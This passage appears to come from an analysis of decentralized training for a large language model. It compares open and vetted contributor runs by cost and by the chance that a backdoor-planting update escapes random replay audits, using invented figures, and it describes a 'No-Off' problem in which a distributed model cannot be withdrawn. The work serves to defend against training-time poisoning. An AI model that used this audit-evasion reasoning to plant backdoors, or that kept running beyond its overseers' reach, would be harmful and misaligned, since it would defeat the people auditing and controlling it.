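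Long proposes dividing the model among contributors so that nobody can ever assemble all the weights, since people would otherwise have little reason to pay for access through the network. This would make audits harder, because an auditor could not run any scan that requires the complete weights. Long also warns of a "No-Off" problem, in which a model spread over many machines keeps running as long as enough owners want it to. If an auditor later found a backdoor, the organiser might be unable to withdraw the model.

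A serious weakness of trusted networks is that approving a member doesn't secure the member's computers. If each of 30 members had a 1% chance of a break-in during the run, the chance of at least one break-in would be 26%. The organiser would know whose machine submitted a bad update, but not necessarily who was behind it.

### Comparing an open run with a trusted run

Suppose that an organiser wants to train a model the size of Covenant-72B, which would cost $1.05 million on trusted machines. The organiser can either open the run to anyone and replay a lot of the work, or approve a small group and replay little. The figures below are invented, except that 70 is the minimum number of participants in Covenant-72B:

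| Assumption | Open run | Trusted run |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors over the whole run | 70 | 20 |
| Chance that a given contributor is malicious or has a break-in | 1% | 0.5% |
| Chance of at least one such contributor | 51% | 10% |
| Payment to contributors | $630,000 | $840,000 |
| Share of updates replayed | 30% | 3% |
| Cost of replay | $315,000 | $32,000 |
| Cost of vetting | None | $40,000 |
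| Total cost | $945,000 | $912,000 |

Suppose also that one auditor chooses updates at random, that a replay always exposes tampering, and that contributors' risks are independent. If there are several attackers, the calculation treats them as one. Let A be the chance that there is an attacker, q the audit fraction and b the number of updates the attacker tampers with. The chance that an attack takes place and escapes the audit is about

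$$A\,(1-q)^b$$

This gives very different results depending on how many updates the attacker needs:

| Updates tampered with | Undetected attack, open run | Undetected attack, trusted run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 9% |
| 5 | 8% | 8% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 7% |
| 50 | Under 0.01% | 2% |

The trusted run is much safer against an attacker who needs only one update, because fewer attackers get in and neither audit is likely to catch them. Against an attacker who needs ten, the open run is safer. To match the open run's 1.4%, the trusted run would have to replay about 17% of the updates, which would raise its total cost to about $1.06 million, slightly more than training the model on trusted machines.

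In this example, vetting matters less than the number of contributors. If approved members were as risky as strangers, at 1% each, the trusted run's chance of an undetected single-update attack would rise from 9% to 18%, still about half the open run's. But its chance of an undetected ten-update attack would be 13%, about nine times the open run's.

The choice therefore depends heavily on how many updates it takes to plant a lasting backdoor in a model of this size, which the experiments described earlier don't establish. An organiser could investigate this before the run by planting backdoors in a smaller model trained the same way, although the number might change with model size.
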